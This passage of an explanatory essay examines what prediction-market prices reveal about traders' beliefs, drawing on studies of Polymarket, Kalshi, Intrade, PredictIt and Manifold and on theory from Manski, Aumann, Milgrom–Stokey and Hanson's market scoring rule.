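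Traders then bet on whether most of the marbles in an urn were blue, after each had received a different and slightly inaccurate count. When 47 of the 100 marbles were blue, for example, four traders could be certain that most were not blue, two should have put the chance of a blue majority at one in three, and five had learned nothing and should have stayed at 50%. The mean of these beliefs is 28.8%. Traders with log utility should therefore produce a price of 29 cents on the dollar, while traders who stake everything should produce a price of 45 cents, since five of the 11 put the chance higher than 45%.

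Mantovani and Filippin found no significant difference between prices in markets of cautious traders and prices in markets of bold ones. The method of trading mattered more. Final prices were closer to the mean belief when people traded continuously through an order book, and tended to stay nearer to 50 when the experimenters collected all the orders and executed them at a single price.

This result fits poorly with the theory, which predicts that bold traders will keep prices nearer to 50 than cautious ones do. Risk aversion may still matter, because with 20 markets of each kind, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only a large effect, and a single gamble is a rough measure of how someone will trade. But the result suggests that knowing traders' risk aversion may be less useful for interpreting a real price than the formulas imply.

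### When the other side is a program

In all of these models, traders submit their demands and the market sets a price that balances them. On a site with an automated market maker, traders arrive one at a time and each moves the price. If they were risk-neutral and had enough money, each would push the price all the way to their own belief, so the price would reflect only the latest trader's belief.

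Risk-averse traders stop trading before the price reaches their own belief. In *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets*, Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues (2014) studied traders with constant absolute risk aversion who face a common type of market maker, whose formula changes the log-odds of the price linearly with the number of contracts sold. Each trader moves the log-odds part of the way towards their own belief, and more risk-averse traders move them less far. For example, a trader who thinks an event is 90% likely and finds the price at 50 cents might move it to 75 cents, which is halfway on the log-odds scale.

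*Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) proved that the price settles down if the traders keep coming back. With constant absolute risk aversion, it settles at Pennock and Wellman's average of log-odds, whatever order people trade in. The average includes the program as one more participant, whose "belief" is its opening price. Suppose the program opens at 50 cents and faces two traders, who believe 50% and 1%, and that all three have equal weight. The final price is about 18 cents, instead of the 9 cents that the two traders' beliefs would give without the program. With 50 traders of each kind, the program's influence almost disappears and the price is 9.3 cents.

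If traders' bets depend on their wealth, as they do under log utility, the order in which they trade can affect the final price, because early trades change how much money people have left to bet. Yu and colleagues give an example with two fairly bold traders and three possible outcomes, in which the final price of one outcome is 44.5 or 48 cents depending on who trades first. They prove that this effect fades as the number of traders grows, provided that traders arrive at random and each trader's beliefs and wealth are independent of the others'.

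These results apply quite directly to Manifold, whose formula sets prices just as a market maker with log utility would. But they also rely on the assumption that every trader keeps returning until nobody wants to trade any more, which is harder to accept because many people bet once and never look at the question again.

### Why the spread stays hidden

Wolfers and Zitzewitz are more convincing than Manski about the mean belief. The price is probably a good estimate of traders' average belief if traders are moderately risk-averse, their wealth is unrelated to their beliefs, most of their beliefs are within 10 or 20 points of the price, and the price isn't close to $0 or $1. Manski's wide limits are correct for his model, but people don't bet the way the model assumes.

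On the spread of beliefs, Manski's conclusion survives, and risk aversion makes it stronger in one respect. In his market, an observer who could somehow try out every price and see how many contracts people wanted at each would discover the whole distribution of beliefs, because at every price the observer would learn what share of traders believed something higher. Under log utility, the same experiment would reveal much less. If the traders' total wealth is Y and their mean belief is m, then at any price p their combined demand for YES is:

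Y(m − p) / (p(1 − p))

The spread of beliefs doesn't appear in this formula. A crowd split between 2% and 98% would respond to every price exactly as a crowd in which everyone believed 50% would. Pennock and Wellman proved a similar result for constant absolute risk aversion, where the group's combined demand is the same as that of a single trader whose belief equals the market price and whose risk tolerance is the sum of everyone's.

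The number of contracts that people hold is more informative, because it doesn't cancel out. Under log utility, the near-agreement crowd with a price of about 60 cents would hold about 200 pairs of YES and NO contracts, and the polarized crowd would hold about 9,570. In Manski's market, the two crowds held the same number. But a large number could also mean that traders are rich or tolerant of risk. If everyone's risk tolerance doubled under constant absolute risk aversion, they would hold twice as many contracts at the same price, with no change in their beliefs.

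The same ambiguity affects individual bets. At 60 cents, an order for 158 YES contracts could come from a trader with log utility who has $100 and believes the probability is 98%, or from one who has $200 and believes it is 79%. Mantovani and Filippin similarly argue that an outsider can't separate a trader's attitude to risk from their beliefs by looking at a bid. Wolfers and Zitzewitz ran into this problem when they combined a market price with an opinion poll to estimate beliefs about the 2004 US election. Their estimates of the mean hardly changed with the utility function they assumed, but their estimates of the spread changed a lot.

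## Whose beliefs count most in the price?

If traders have log utility, the price is their wealth-weighted mean belief, which can differ greatly from the ordinary mean if rich and poor traders disagree.

Suppose 1,000 traders have $1,000 each and believe an event has a 40% chance, while one trader has $30 million and believes it has a 90% chance. Then:

p = ($1 million × 0.4 + $30 million × 0.9) / $31 million = 0.884

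The price is about 88 cents, although 1,000 of the 1,001 traders put the probability at 40% and the unweighted mean belief is 40.05%. With log utility, the rich trader would produce this price by spending about $4.2 million on YES, only 14% of the fortune. The others would each spend $547 on NO, more than half of what they have.

A trader's weight in the price depends on how much money they are prepared to bet. If the rich trader bet only a tenth as much as log utility implies at every price, the $30 million would count as $3 million, and the price would be 77.5 cents.

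The formula also assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price, which is hard to believe of someone with 97% of the money. If the rich trader knew how the others would respond, and everyone traded at a single final price, the rich trader would do best to stop buying at about 70 cents. The trader would hold 1.5 million contracts instead of 4.7 million, but would expect nearly four times the profit because each contract would cost much less.

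### The French bettor on Polymarket

In autumn 2024 a French trader calling himself Théo bet about $30 million on Donald Trump through several Polymarket accounts. *The French 'whale' who made massive pro-Trump bets* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that he split the bets into small pieces to avoid driving up the price. One account made more than 450 bets against Kamala Harris in ten hours, some for only $5. Théo said he wanted to make money and had no political agenda. He also said that polls were understating Trump's support and that he had staked most of his liquid assets.

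Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* (2024) estimates that Polymarket would have given Trump about a 54% chance without Théo, instead of 60%. Until early October, Polymarket's price was usually about 4 points above the Metaculus forecast, and the gap grew to as much as 13 points while Théo was buying. Just before the election, the Metaculus forecast was 50%. If Théo believed that Trump had a 90% chance, his belief would have needed one-sixth of the total weight to move a money-weighted average from 54% to 60%.

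That estimate is rough, because other traders may also have changed their minds in October. Prices on other real-money markets rose too. The post attributes this to people trading on price differences between sites, but other traders may have independently agreed with Théo.

Its more general argument is harder to answer. If Théo had had half as much money to bet, the price would have been lower, but Trump's chance of winning would have been the same. A large bet is some evidence that the bettor has thought carefully, but the strength of that evidence isn't proportional to the bettor's wealth.

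Trump's victory is only weak evidence about which of the two figures was right. Astral Codex Ten calculates that someone who was 90% sure that 50% was right should still be 88% sure after Trump won.

### The marginal-trader hypothesis

Economists have another explanation of how prices can be accurate when most traders are not. Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues (1992), in *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*, studied the Iowa market on the 1988 US presidential election, in which 192 members of the University of Iowa community invested about $5,000. Its contracts paid according to each candidate's share of the vote, so prices forecast vote shares instead of chances of winning. On the eve of the election, prices implied that George H. W. Bush would lead Michael Dukakis by 8.1 points. Bush won by 7.9, and all six major final polls missed by more than a point.

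The traders were strongly biased toward their own candidates. After the third debate, 80% of Dukakis's supporters thought his side had done better, compared with 22% of Bush's supporters. Supporters of each candidate also tended to buy that candidate's contracts.

Forsythe and colleagues proposed that a small group of unbiased "marginal traders" had kept the price accurate by buying from people who valued a contract too little and selling to people who valued it too much. They counted a trader as marginal if, on at least three days late in the campaign, the trader left an offer within two cents of the day's last price or had an offer accepted. Only 22 traders qualified. They had invested an average of $56 each, compared with $21 for the rest, and their median annualized return was 9.6%, compared with zero. Their purchases showed no significant bias towards their own candidate.

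When the price averages traders' beliefs, by contrast, biased traders pull it towards their own beliefs unless their errors cancel. Suppose, in an ordinary YES/NO market, that biased traders have three-quarters of the money and believe the probability of YES is 60%, while unbiased traders have the rest and believe it is 50%. If all of them have log utility, the price is 57.5 cents. But if the unbiased traders are risk-neutral, they will keep betting against the others as long as the price is above 50 cents, and they can hold it at 50 cents by staking 60% of their money.

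The marginal traders in Iowa also had about a quarter of the money. The explanation works only if they responded much more strongly to mispricing, dollar for dollar, than everyone else did. The study doesn't measure this directly. It also too quickly rejects the possibility that the biases cancelled out, on the ground that Bush's supporters were underrepresented among the traders. Two groups with equal money that are too optimistic about opposite candidates can produce the right average whatever the actual vote is. In a later paper, Forsythe, Rietz and Ross (1999) acknowledged that they had "no direct test of this conjecture".

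### One large trader on Intrade

Traders who leave offers near the market price aren't necessarily unbiased. In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) examined two years of trades by 6,300 accounts in Intrade's market on the 2012 US election. The busiest 1% of accounts produced 67% of the volume. One trader bet almost entirely on Mitt Romney and lost nearly $7 million.

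On election day, this trader's offers kept Barack Obama's price on Intrade near 70 cents for hours, even as the price rose on Betfair, a larger exchange. The trader spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes that evening holding it there. When the trader paused at about 9 p.m., the Intrade price quickly jumped to the Betfair level.

This trader bought mostly by posting offers that other people accepted, which is how Forsythe and colleagues identified marginal traders. Rothschild and Sethi suspect that the trader was trying to make Romney's campaign look healthier, partly because someone who simply believed in Romney could have bought his contracts more cheaply on Betfair. But they couldn't rule out sincere belief, since betting on Betfair was harder for Americans. Sethi also suggested manipulation when the large Trump bets appeared in 2024, but withdrew the suggestion after Théo's motive became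 known.

A second Intrade account shows why volume is a poor measure of influence. It traded almost 4 million contracts, more than any other account, but usually reversed its trades within a second to profit from small inconsistencies between prices. It never had more than $9,877 at risk. The Romney bettor traded about half as many contracts and had $6.9 million at risk.

In the Intrade records, 87% of those who traded the Obama or Romney contracts never switched sides. If they were betting on their beliefs and had no offsetting bets elsewhere, each of them thought throughout their time in the market that the price was too low for the candidate they backed. So there were lasting differences of opinion, but which side people took doesn't show how large they were.

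### Who traded on Kalshi in 2024?

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, by Harry Crane and Koleman Strumpf, provides the most detailed recent evidence. It uses anonymized records from Kalshi of trading in its election markets from 4 October to 5 November 2024. Kalshi's users were unlike the electorate, as 86% were male and just over half were under 30. By dollar volume, however, the trading came from areas where Trump had received only 28% of the two-party vote, although critics had argued that the unusual mix of users made the markets favour him.

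Crane and Strumpf divided the traders by how often they traded. In this table, the share betting on Trump is a share of the dollars spent on the two main presidential contracts, and it includes money spent on NO contracts for Harris.

| Number of trades | Share of traders | Share of dollar volume | Share betting on Trump | Profit per dollar of volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 27% | −55.9% |
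| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 56% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 59% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | 68% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | 64% | +1.5% |

People who traded once put 73% of their money on Harris. Those who traded more than 100 times put most of theirs on Trump, and they accounted for 93% of the volume.

The data don't include anyone's party, so Crane and Strumpf used the vote in each trader's home zip code. A trader from a place that voted 80% for Trump counted as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. Among people who traded once, "Republican" money was 6.8 percentage points more likely to be on Republican outcomes than "Democratic" money was. Among people with more than 100 trades, the difference was practically zero. When Crane and Strumpf compared only places that had voted overwhelmingly for one party, the difference was still close to zero for these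 frequent traders, but more than 30 points for the least active traders.

This is good evidence that the local politics of Kalshi's users didn't affect its prices in any simple way. Crane and Strumpf go further and call it direct confirmation of the marginal-trader hypothesis, but there are several reasons to doubt that.

- **Volume isn't weight in the price.** Someone who repeatedly buys and sells the same contract adds a lot of volume without taking much of a position. If we count only the money spent buying the two main presidential contracts, traders with more than 100 trades account for about 55% of it, not 93%.
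- **Some of the busiest traders may not have been expressing a view.** About four-fifths of the frequent traders' volume came from people with substantial purchases on both sides. They may have been earning the bid-ask spread, in which case their purchases say little about who they thought would win. Among frequent traders who mostly stuck to one side, a partisan difference of 4.8 points remained.
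- **The price may have come from elsewhere.** Kalshi's price stayed close to those on Polymarket and Betfair, and Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that they can't tell which exchange was leading.

Kalshi was more accurate than the poll-based models. Crane and Strumpf measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the result, coded as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. In the national race, Kalshi averaged 0.185 over the final month, and the three models averaged between 0.241 and 0.252. But all these daily scores depend on one result, and any forecaster who gave Trump a higher chance would have scored better. Kalshi was less accurate than the FiveThirtyEight model in 24 races for the House of Representatives, where people had traded only $236,000 in total.

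The study provides much less evidence about what traders believed. Some people who bought Harris contracts may only have wanted to support her. The study found no connection between frequent traders' politics and their bets, but those traders didn't necessarily agree with each other. More than a third of the money they spent on the main contracts went to bets against Trump.

### What a position cap does

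An exchange can limit the influence of rich traders by capping their bets. PredictIt, a small US exchange, allowed each person to invest no more than $850 in a contract. If the trader with $30 million in the earlier example could spend only $850, the price would fall from 88 cents to about 40.05 cents, almost exactly the mean belief.

Crane and Strumpf compared Kalshi with PredictIt's 2016 market on Trump against Hillary Clinton, for which they had some traders' party registrations. Registered Republicans bet 58% of their contracts on Trump, and registered Democrats 36%. This 22-point gap is far larger than the average gaps on Kalshi. They argue that PredictIt's cap on investments stopped profit-seeking traders from investing enough to outweigh people betting with their party.

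That is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the cap. PredictIt was smaller and attracted people unusually interested in politics, and the data cover a different election and a much longer period. Only 239 of the 962 traders were registered with a major party. The party gaps on Kalshi are also based on zip codes, which blur differences between individuals. Some PredictIt traders even seem to have bet against their hopes, since verified donors to Clinton bought Trump contracts more heavily than similar traders did, perhaps as insurance against her losing.

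Over the final month of the 2024 election, PredictIt, which caps how much each trader can stake, gave Trump an average chance of 53%, while exchanges without such a cap gave him 57 to 60%. PredictIt's Brier score of 0.219 was also worse than theirs. A cap may therefore make a price a better guide to what the average trader believes but a worse forecast, if the traders with the most money know more than the others.

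### Does money flow to better forecasters?

Richer traders might know more. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that if accurate traders become wealthier over time, the wealth-weighted mean of traders' beliefs may be a better forecast than the ordinary mean.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out how this would happen. A Kelly bettor stakes the fraction of wealth that gives the fastest long-run growth, which amounts to having log utility. A bettor who gives the event probability q when the price is p has their wealth multiplied by q/p if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't.

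In the opening example, suppose the event doesn't happen. The rich trader's wealth falls from $30 million to $25.8 million, while the other traders' combined wealth rises from $1 million to $5.2 million. If they all bet again on a similar event without changing their beliefs, the price will be about 82 cents instead of 88. If the event does happen, the next price will be about 89 cents.

These transfers follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities from evidence, with each trader's share of the money serving as the probability that this trader is right. In one simulation, 100 traders started with equal wealth and beliefs spread randomly between 0 and 100%, and bet repeatedly on the same kind of event. After 15 rounds, in 10 of which the event had happened, the richest traders were those who put the probability at about 67%. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed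 the share of rounds in which the event had happened. No trader ever changed their mind, so the spread of beliefs, counting each trader once, stayed the same.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also proved that, for any sequence of events, the market's total log loss can exceed any trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the money. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.

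For a trader who starts with a thousandth of the money, this limit is 6.9. Over 1,000 bets, that is an extra loss of only 0.007 per bet. But for a single bet the guarantee is very weak, because even if the trader was certain that the event would happen and it did, the price could have been as low as a tenth of a cent.

The number of bets needed depends on how different the beliefs are. If the true chance is 40%, the thousand small traders typically need about five resolved bets to catch up with the rich one who believes 90%. When errors are smaller, money moves to the better forecasters much more slowly. Suppose two equally rich traders always believe 50% and 60%, and the true chance is always 60%. The better forecaster will typically need about 110 resolved bets to hold 90% of their combined money.

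Real markets also differ from this model because new traders bring money they earned elsewhere and losing traders can deposit more. On Kalshi, the busiest traders earned the highest returns, but this doesn't prove that money had moved to the most skilful. Crane and Strumpf note that people whose first bets fail may stop trading, while those whose bets succeed have more money to continue.

Presidential elections come once every four years, and Rothschild and Sethi caution that models of repeated betting don't apply directly to unique events. A trader could build a record across many questions, but skill at forecasting football or inflation may not carry over. For a contract on a one-off event decades away, there may be no similar resolved bets to learn from. Traders can still make money by selling for more than they paid, but that rewards them for predicting what other traders will pay, whether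 or not the event happens.

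## If traders learn from the price, does disagreement survive?

In the models so far, a trader who gives an event a 40% chance still gives it 40% after seeing a price of 88 cents. Many people would instead wonder what the other traders know. Whether they should change their estimates depends on why they and the other traders disagree.

Suppose a doctor has read a new drug's trial results and a lawyer has read the regulator's letters to the manufacturer. They have different information about whether the regulator will approve the drug, and each could learn from the other. Two doctors who have read the same files may still disagree, because one of them has always expected drugs of this kind to fail. Economists would say the two doctors have different priors, meaning that they gave approval different probabilities before seeing the evidence. A price can pool what the doctor and the lawyer know,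 but it can't resolve a disagreement between people who already have the same information.

### Why people with the same prior should agree

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives an example with a coin that may be biased. Two people start by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private, and one gets heads while the other gets tails. The person who saw heads gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and the other gives it 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

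If neither knows how many tosses the other made, a belief of 1/3 could rest on one toss or on several. They may then have to exchange and revise their beliefs repeatedly, but Aumann's theorem implies that they will eventually agree. Under the theorem, if two people have the same prior and their current beliefs are common knowledge, those beliefs must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's belief, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

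The proof begins with the situations that their common knowledge leaves open. In all of them, one person's belief is the same number, q₁, whatever that person has privately learned. The probability of the event given only the common knowledge is an average of these identical beliefs, so it is also q₁. The same argument for the other person gives q₂. Since they share a prior, this probability is the same for both, so q₁ = q₂.

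Common knowledge is a demanding condition, and Aumann shows that the result can fail when people merely know each other's beliefs. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies further assumptions that the proof leaves unstated, including that the shared prior is itself common knowledge. Aumann also noticed that people who respect each other's opinions often keep disagreeing. They may have different priors, or each may suspect that the other interprets the evidence with bias.

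### Why an offer to bet is itself evidence

In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982), Milgrom and Stokey applied this reasoning to trade. In a version of their example, a report about an event has five possible findings. Ann and Bob both know the figures below, but neither has seen the full report.

| Finding | Chance of this finding | Chance of the event, given this finding |
|---|---|---|
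| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

Ann can tell only whether the finding is 1–2, 3–4 or 5. Bob can tell only whether it is 1, 2–3 or 4–5. The actual finding is 3, so Ann knows it is 3 or 4 and puts the chance of the event at two-thirds, while Bob knows it is 2 or 3 and puts the chance at one-third. At a price of 50 cents, Ann wants YES and Bob wants NO, so they trade if they reason no further.

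But Ann can also consider what Bob would infer from her willingness to trade. If the finding were 4, Bob would see 4–5. He knows that Ann would never buy YES after seeing finding 5, so he would infer from her willingness to buy that the finding was 4. He would then put the event's chance at 75% and refuse to buy NO. So if Bob agrees to trade, the finding must be 3 and the chance is exactly 50%. Bob can reason about Ann in the same way. Neither now expects to gain from trading, and if they are even slightly risk-averse, they won't trade.

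Milgrom and Stokey proved a general version of this result. Suppose risk-averse traders have already made every trade they want and agree on what any new evidence would mean. If they then receive private information, they won't trade on it, provided it is common knowledge that a trade happens only if everyone involved accepts it. Traders may begin with different priors about the event itself, but they will bet on that difference at the start and then keep their contracts.

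In a large market, traders can't follow each other's reasoning, but they can all see the price. The economist Sanford Grossman showed in 1976 that a price can summarize all the traders' information, so that each trader learns more from the price than from their own information. But, as Knowledge at Wharton explains, if people could get all the information free from the price, nobody would pay to collect any, and the price would have nothing to summarize. Grossman concluded that when information is costly, prices must also contain some noise, meaning movements unrelated to information, so that people who do the research can profit from it.

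### Why people trade anyway

Real people trade a great deal, and Beygelzimer and colleagues observe after describing the theory that "trade happens". Different priors are one possible reason, although in Milgrom and Stokey's model they explain only the first round of trading. Some people trade for insurance, which the theorem rules out by assumption. Others bet for fun or to support a candidate. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* suggests that Kalshi users who traded only once came closest to betting as political expression. Traders with these motives can keep a market going because better-informed traders can profit from them.

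Traders may also fail to consider why anyone would bet against them. Eyster, Rabin and Vayanos (2019), in *Financial markets where traders neglect the informational content of prices*, modelled traders who don't fully appreciate what a price implies about other people's information. A market of such traders produces more trading than a market of fully rational ones, and the amount of trading per person grows with the size of the market.

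Heavy trading is therefore poor evidence that traders have different priors. Ann and Bob share a prior, but they would still trade if neither considered what the other's offer implied.

### Beliefs before and after seeing the price

Manski also considered what happens if traders learn from the price in his market, where everyone stakes their whole budget. Suppose half of them believe an event has a 20% chance and half believe 80%, with the price at 50 cents. After seeing the price, everyone moves halfway towards it, so their beliefs become 35% and 65%. This halves the spread of beliefs, from 60 percentage points to 30. But the same people still believe the chance is above 50% and put all their money on YES, so the price stays at 50 cents.

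Manski showed that the price stays the same even if traders revise their beliefs by different proportions, as long as each trader's belief stays on the same side of the price and budgets are unrelated to the revised beliefs.

Under log utility, the price in this example also stays at 50 cents, because the mean belief is still 50%, but the traders bet less. With $100 each, they would hold 120 contracts apiece before revising their beliefs and 60 afterwards. The price also depends on who is more willing to learn. If the 20% group moves halfway to the price and the 80% group doesn't move, the price settles at 60 cents, with beliefs of 40% and 80%. In the general formula that Beygelzimer and colleagues derived, a trader's influence is proportional to their wealth multiplied by the weight they keep on their own opinion, so stubborn traders have more influence whether or not they have good reason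 to be stubborn.

Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that betting half as much as log utility implies is equivalent to moving one's belief halfway to the price and then betting the full amount implied by the new belief. Someone who sees only the smaller bet can't tell whether the trader is cautious or has moved their belief toward the price.

The spread of traders' beliefs before they see the price can differ from the spread afterwards. In the 20% and 80% example, beliefs would be 60 points apart in a survey taken before the market opened and 30 points apart in one taken later, but the price is 50 cents with either spread. The earlier survey would be more useful for getting independent opinions, while the later one would better describe the beliefs people were acting on.

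Manski left open the question of how much real traders learn from prices. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) provides some indirect evidence from 817 Manifold markets. Rasooly and Rozzi pushed the price up or down by 5 points in randomly chosen markets and left the others alone. Only about 25% of the effect had disappeared after a week, and 44% after 60 days. One explanation is that other traders treated the new price as information. Where Metaculus had the same question, giving traders another estimate to consult, 47% of the effect disappeared within a week, compared with 23% elsewhere. That fits the explanation, but the difference was only weakly significant.

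A price can also stay wrong if nobody learns from it. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulation, 11 traders with fixed, widely spread beliefs reversed only about 40% of a push to the price because they had too little money to undo the rest.

### Why the price can react too little to news

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2015) showed in *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects* that the price reacts too little to news when traders have different priors and can invest only a limited amount of money, even if they all see the same news and interpret it correctly.

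They illustrate the idea with a football match between Italy and Denmark. Suppose traders' priors for an Italian win are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and all of them stake the same budget. Without any news, the price of YES on Italy would open at 50 cents. But just before the market opens, everyone learns something that is four times as likely to be true if Italy will win as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, each trader multiplies their odds on Italy by four. Someone who started at 50% (odds of 1 to 1) is now at 80% (4 to 1).

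At a price of 80 cents, only traders who started above 50% would want YES. They have half the money, but YES buyers would have to put up 80% of it, so the price has to be lower. It opens at 66.7 cents. The two-thirds of traders who started above 33.3% now believe Italy's chance is more than 66.7%. Because a fixed budget buys fewer YES contracts when the price is higher, some of the money has to come from people who were initially more doubtful about Italy.

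A wider spread of priors weakens the price's reaction. Under Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula, the price would open at 80 cents after the same news if everyone started at 50%. It would open at 74 cents if about 93% of traders started between 25% and 75%, and at 59 cents if about 65% started below 10% or above 90%. If traders were split equally between 2% and 98%, it would open at 50 cents with or without the news, because the doubters would move only to about 7.5% and nobody would change sides.

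In principle, then, a price's reaction to news could reveal a spread of beliefs that the price level alone does not. But we would need to know how strong the news was and how traders feel about risk. With priors spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the same news gives an opening price of 72 cents if traders have log utility, but 80 cents if they have constant absolute risk aversion and equal risk tolerance, in which case the underreaction disappears.

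In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the price underreacts to news that traders have when they first take positions, but later news multiplies the odds implied by the price by the full amount, even if no one trades. A second piece of equally strong news would raise the price from 66.7 to 88.9 cents, while an observer who had started at 50% would move from 80% to 94%. Because the gap between them narrows, the price would seem to the observer to be catching up.

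Real prices sometimes react too little to news. In *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, Angelini and De Angelis (2026) compared Kalshi's prices during 1,438 basketball games with a statistical estimate of each team's chance of winning. When the estimate rose by 10 percentage points in a minute, the price typically rose by about 6.4 points in the same minute, then drifted further in the same direction. They attribute this to limited attention and the difficulty of trading, since prices responded less completely to eye-catching events when markets were illiquid. Nearly all of these markets had been open for at least a day before the game, so Ottaviani and Sørensen's basic model would predict a full response to news during play. A slow reaction alone is therefore not a sign that traders' priors differ widely.

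### A good forecast that nobody started with

The economist Alex Tabarrok replied to Manski in a 2004 Marginal Revolution post, *More on what Prediction Markets Mean*. He accepted that the price need not equal the traders' mean belief, but questioned whether anyone had claimed it did. He wrote that supporters of prediction markets argue that the price is a good predictor, perhaps the best one, and that Manski had not shown that any other way of combining people's information would predict better.

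Tabarrok is right that a good forecast need not be an average of beliefs. If both people in Aumann's example had tossed heads, each would have given the next toss a 67% chance of heads, making their mean belief 67%. Someone who knew about both tosses would say 75%, so a price of 75 cents would be a better forecast than the mean, even though neither person had started with that belief.

Still, Tabarrok's reply does not support Polymarket's description of the price as a belief, and it does not weaken Manski's argument about the spread of beliefs. Asking traders for their probabilities, as Manski suggested, would show how much they disagree, though he offered no evidence that their answers would forecast better than the price.

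## What does a price mean when few people trade?

The models so far assume that people keep trading until nobody wants to trade at the current price. In a thin market, where a small order can move the price, they often stop much sooner. The latest price may be days old, and the people who disagree with it may have decided correcting it isn't worth the trouble.

Thin markets are common. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. They left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading, but the median contract still attracted only $8,982 in trading over its life, and the median trade was $35.

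### Where the displayed number comes from

One of their examples is a contract on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Six days before the official figure came out, the best bid for YES was 28 cents and the best ask was 32. Kalshi's website displayed 28%, because the last trade had been at 28 cents. Polymarket, which normally displays the midpoint, would have shown 30%. If one person had bought a single contract at 32 cents, Kalshi's figure would have risen to 32%, even if every other offer had stayed the same.

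The last trade may also be old. Angelini (2026), in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, collected Kalshi's inflation prices at set times before each official release. The latest available price was about six hours old on average, and sometimes more than 23.

Old prices can contradict newer ones. Suppose the contract on inflation above 0.3% last traded at 28 cents yesterday, and the one on inflation above 0.4% traded at 30 cents this morning, after bad news. Subtracting the second price from the first gives a chance of −2% that inflation will be above 0.3% but no higher than 0.4%. Angelini sets such negative values to zero and rescales the rest. Traders may all have changed their minds overnight, so the contradiction doesn't mean that they disagree.

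The midpoint between the best bid and the best ask depends on orders instead of trades, but people can leave orders open and forget about them. A single new order can also move the midpoint. If the best bid is 34 cents and the best ask is 40, a new bid of 39 cents raises the midpoint from 37 to 39.5 cents without a trade.

On Manifold, an automated market maker's quote stays where the last bettor left it, for months if nobody else bets. Such quotes always look current because anyone can trade at them.

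Kalshi's help page *Price Graph* describes the percentages on its charts as the "consensus beliefs of market participants", not "absolute probabilities". In a market with few trades, "consensus" overstates the agreement behind a percentage, which can come from just two people who traded $35 the day before.

### People with no reason to trade

Fees widen the range of beliefs at which people have no reason to accept an offer. Under a fee schedule filed with the CFTC, Kalshi charged people who accepted an offer 0.07 × P × (1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars. In the inflation market, that adds about 1.5 cents to the 32-cent price of YES and 1.4 cents to the 72-cent price of NO. Buying YES is therefore worthwhile only for someone who believes the chance is above 33.5%, and buying NO only for someone who believes it is below 26.6%. The last trade would still be at 28 cents however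 many people held beliefs between those two numbers.

People in that range can post offers of their own. Kalshi calls someone who posts an offer a maker and someone who accepts one a taker. The maker gets a better price but may never find a taker. Suppose an offer to buy YES at 28 cents has a 60% chance of finding one. A trader with belief q then expects a profit, in dollars per contract, of:

- q − 0.335 from buying now at 32 cents, including the fee
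- 0.6 × (q − 0.28) from posting an offer at 28 cents

Only people who believe the chance is above about 42% would buy YES immediately, and only those who believe it is below about 18% would buy NO. Everyone else would rather wait, so trades tend to involve at least one person whose belief is quite far from the price.

This calculation uses the model of Bürgi and colleagues, who also tried to estimate how much Kalshi's traders disagree. In the model, the bid-ask spread widens when traders disagree more or when an offer is less likely to find a taker. Many combinations of the two fitted traders' average returns almost equally well. If the chance of finding a taker is 60%, the best fit has beliefs with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, but they assumed the 60% rather than estimated it.

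In the model, the same crowd can produce a narrow or a wide bid-ask spread, depending on whether traders expect others to accept their offers. If they do, they will post offers for a small improvement in price. If they don't, they hold out for a larger improvement, which makes a trade less attractive to the other side.

### How much money moves the price?

The economist Robin Hanson designed an automated market maker for thin markets, called the logarithmic market scoring rule. If the program has sold y YES contracts and n NO contracts, its YES price is:

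p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The number b, which the market's sponsor chooses, determines how slowly the price moves. A trader pays the resulting increase in this cost function:

C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

When someone buys only YES, n stays the same. The first formula implies that 1 − p = e^(n/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), so C can also be written as n − b × ln(1 − p). Moving the price from p₀ up to p₁ therefore costs:

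b × ln((1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁))

With b = $100, raising the price from 10 to 30 cents costs 100 × ln(0.9/0.7), or about $25. The buyer gets 135 contracts at an average price of about 19 cents, and the implied probability triples. Raising the price from 1 cent to 3 cents costs only $2.

Reversing these moves costs other traders much more. Someone who buys NO to lower the price from p₁ back to p₀ pays b × ln(p₁/p₀), which is about $110 in both cases. If the true chance is 10%, a trader who lowers the price from 30 cents to 10 cents can expect a profit of about $12. If the true chance is 1%, a trader who lowers it from 3 cents to 1 cent can expect a profit of 92 cents, with $110 tied up until the contract resolves. A $2 bet on an unlikely event can therefore leave the price wrong, with hardly anyone having a reason to correct it.

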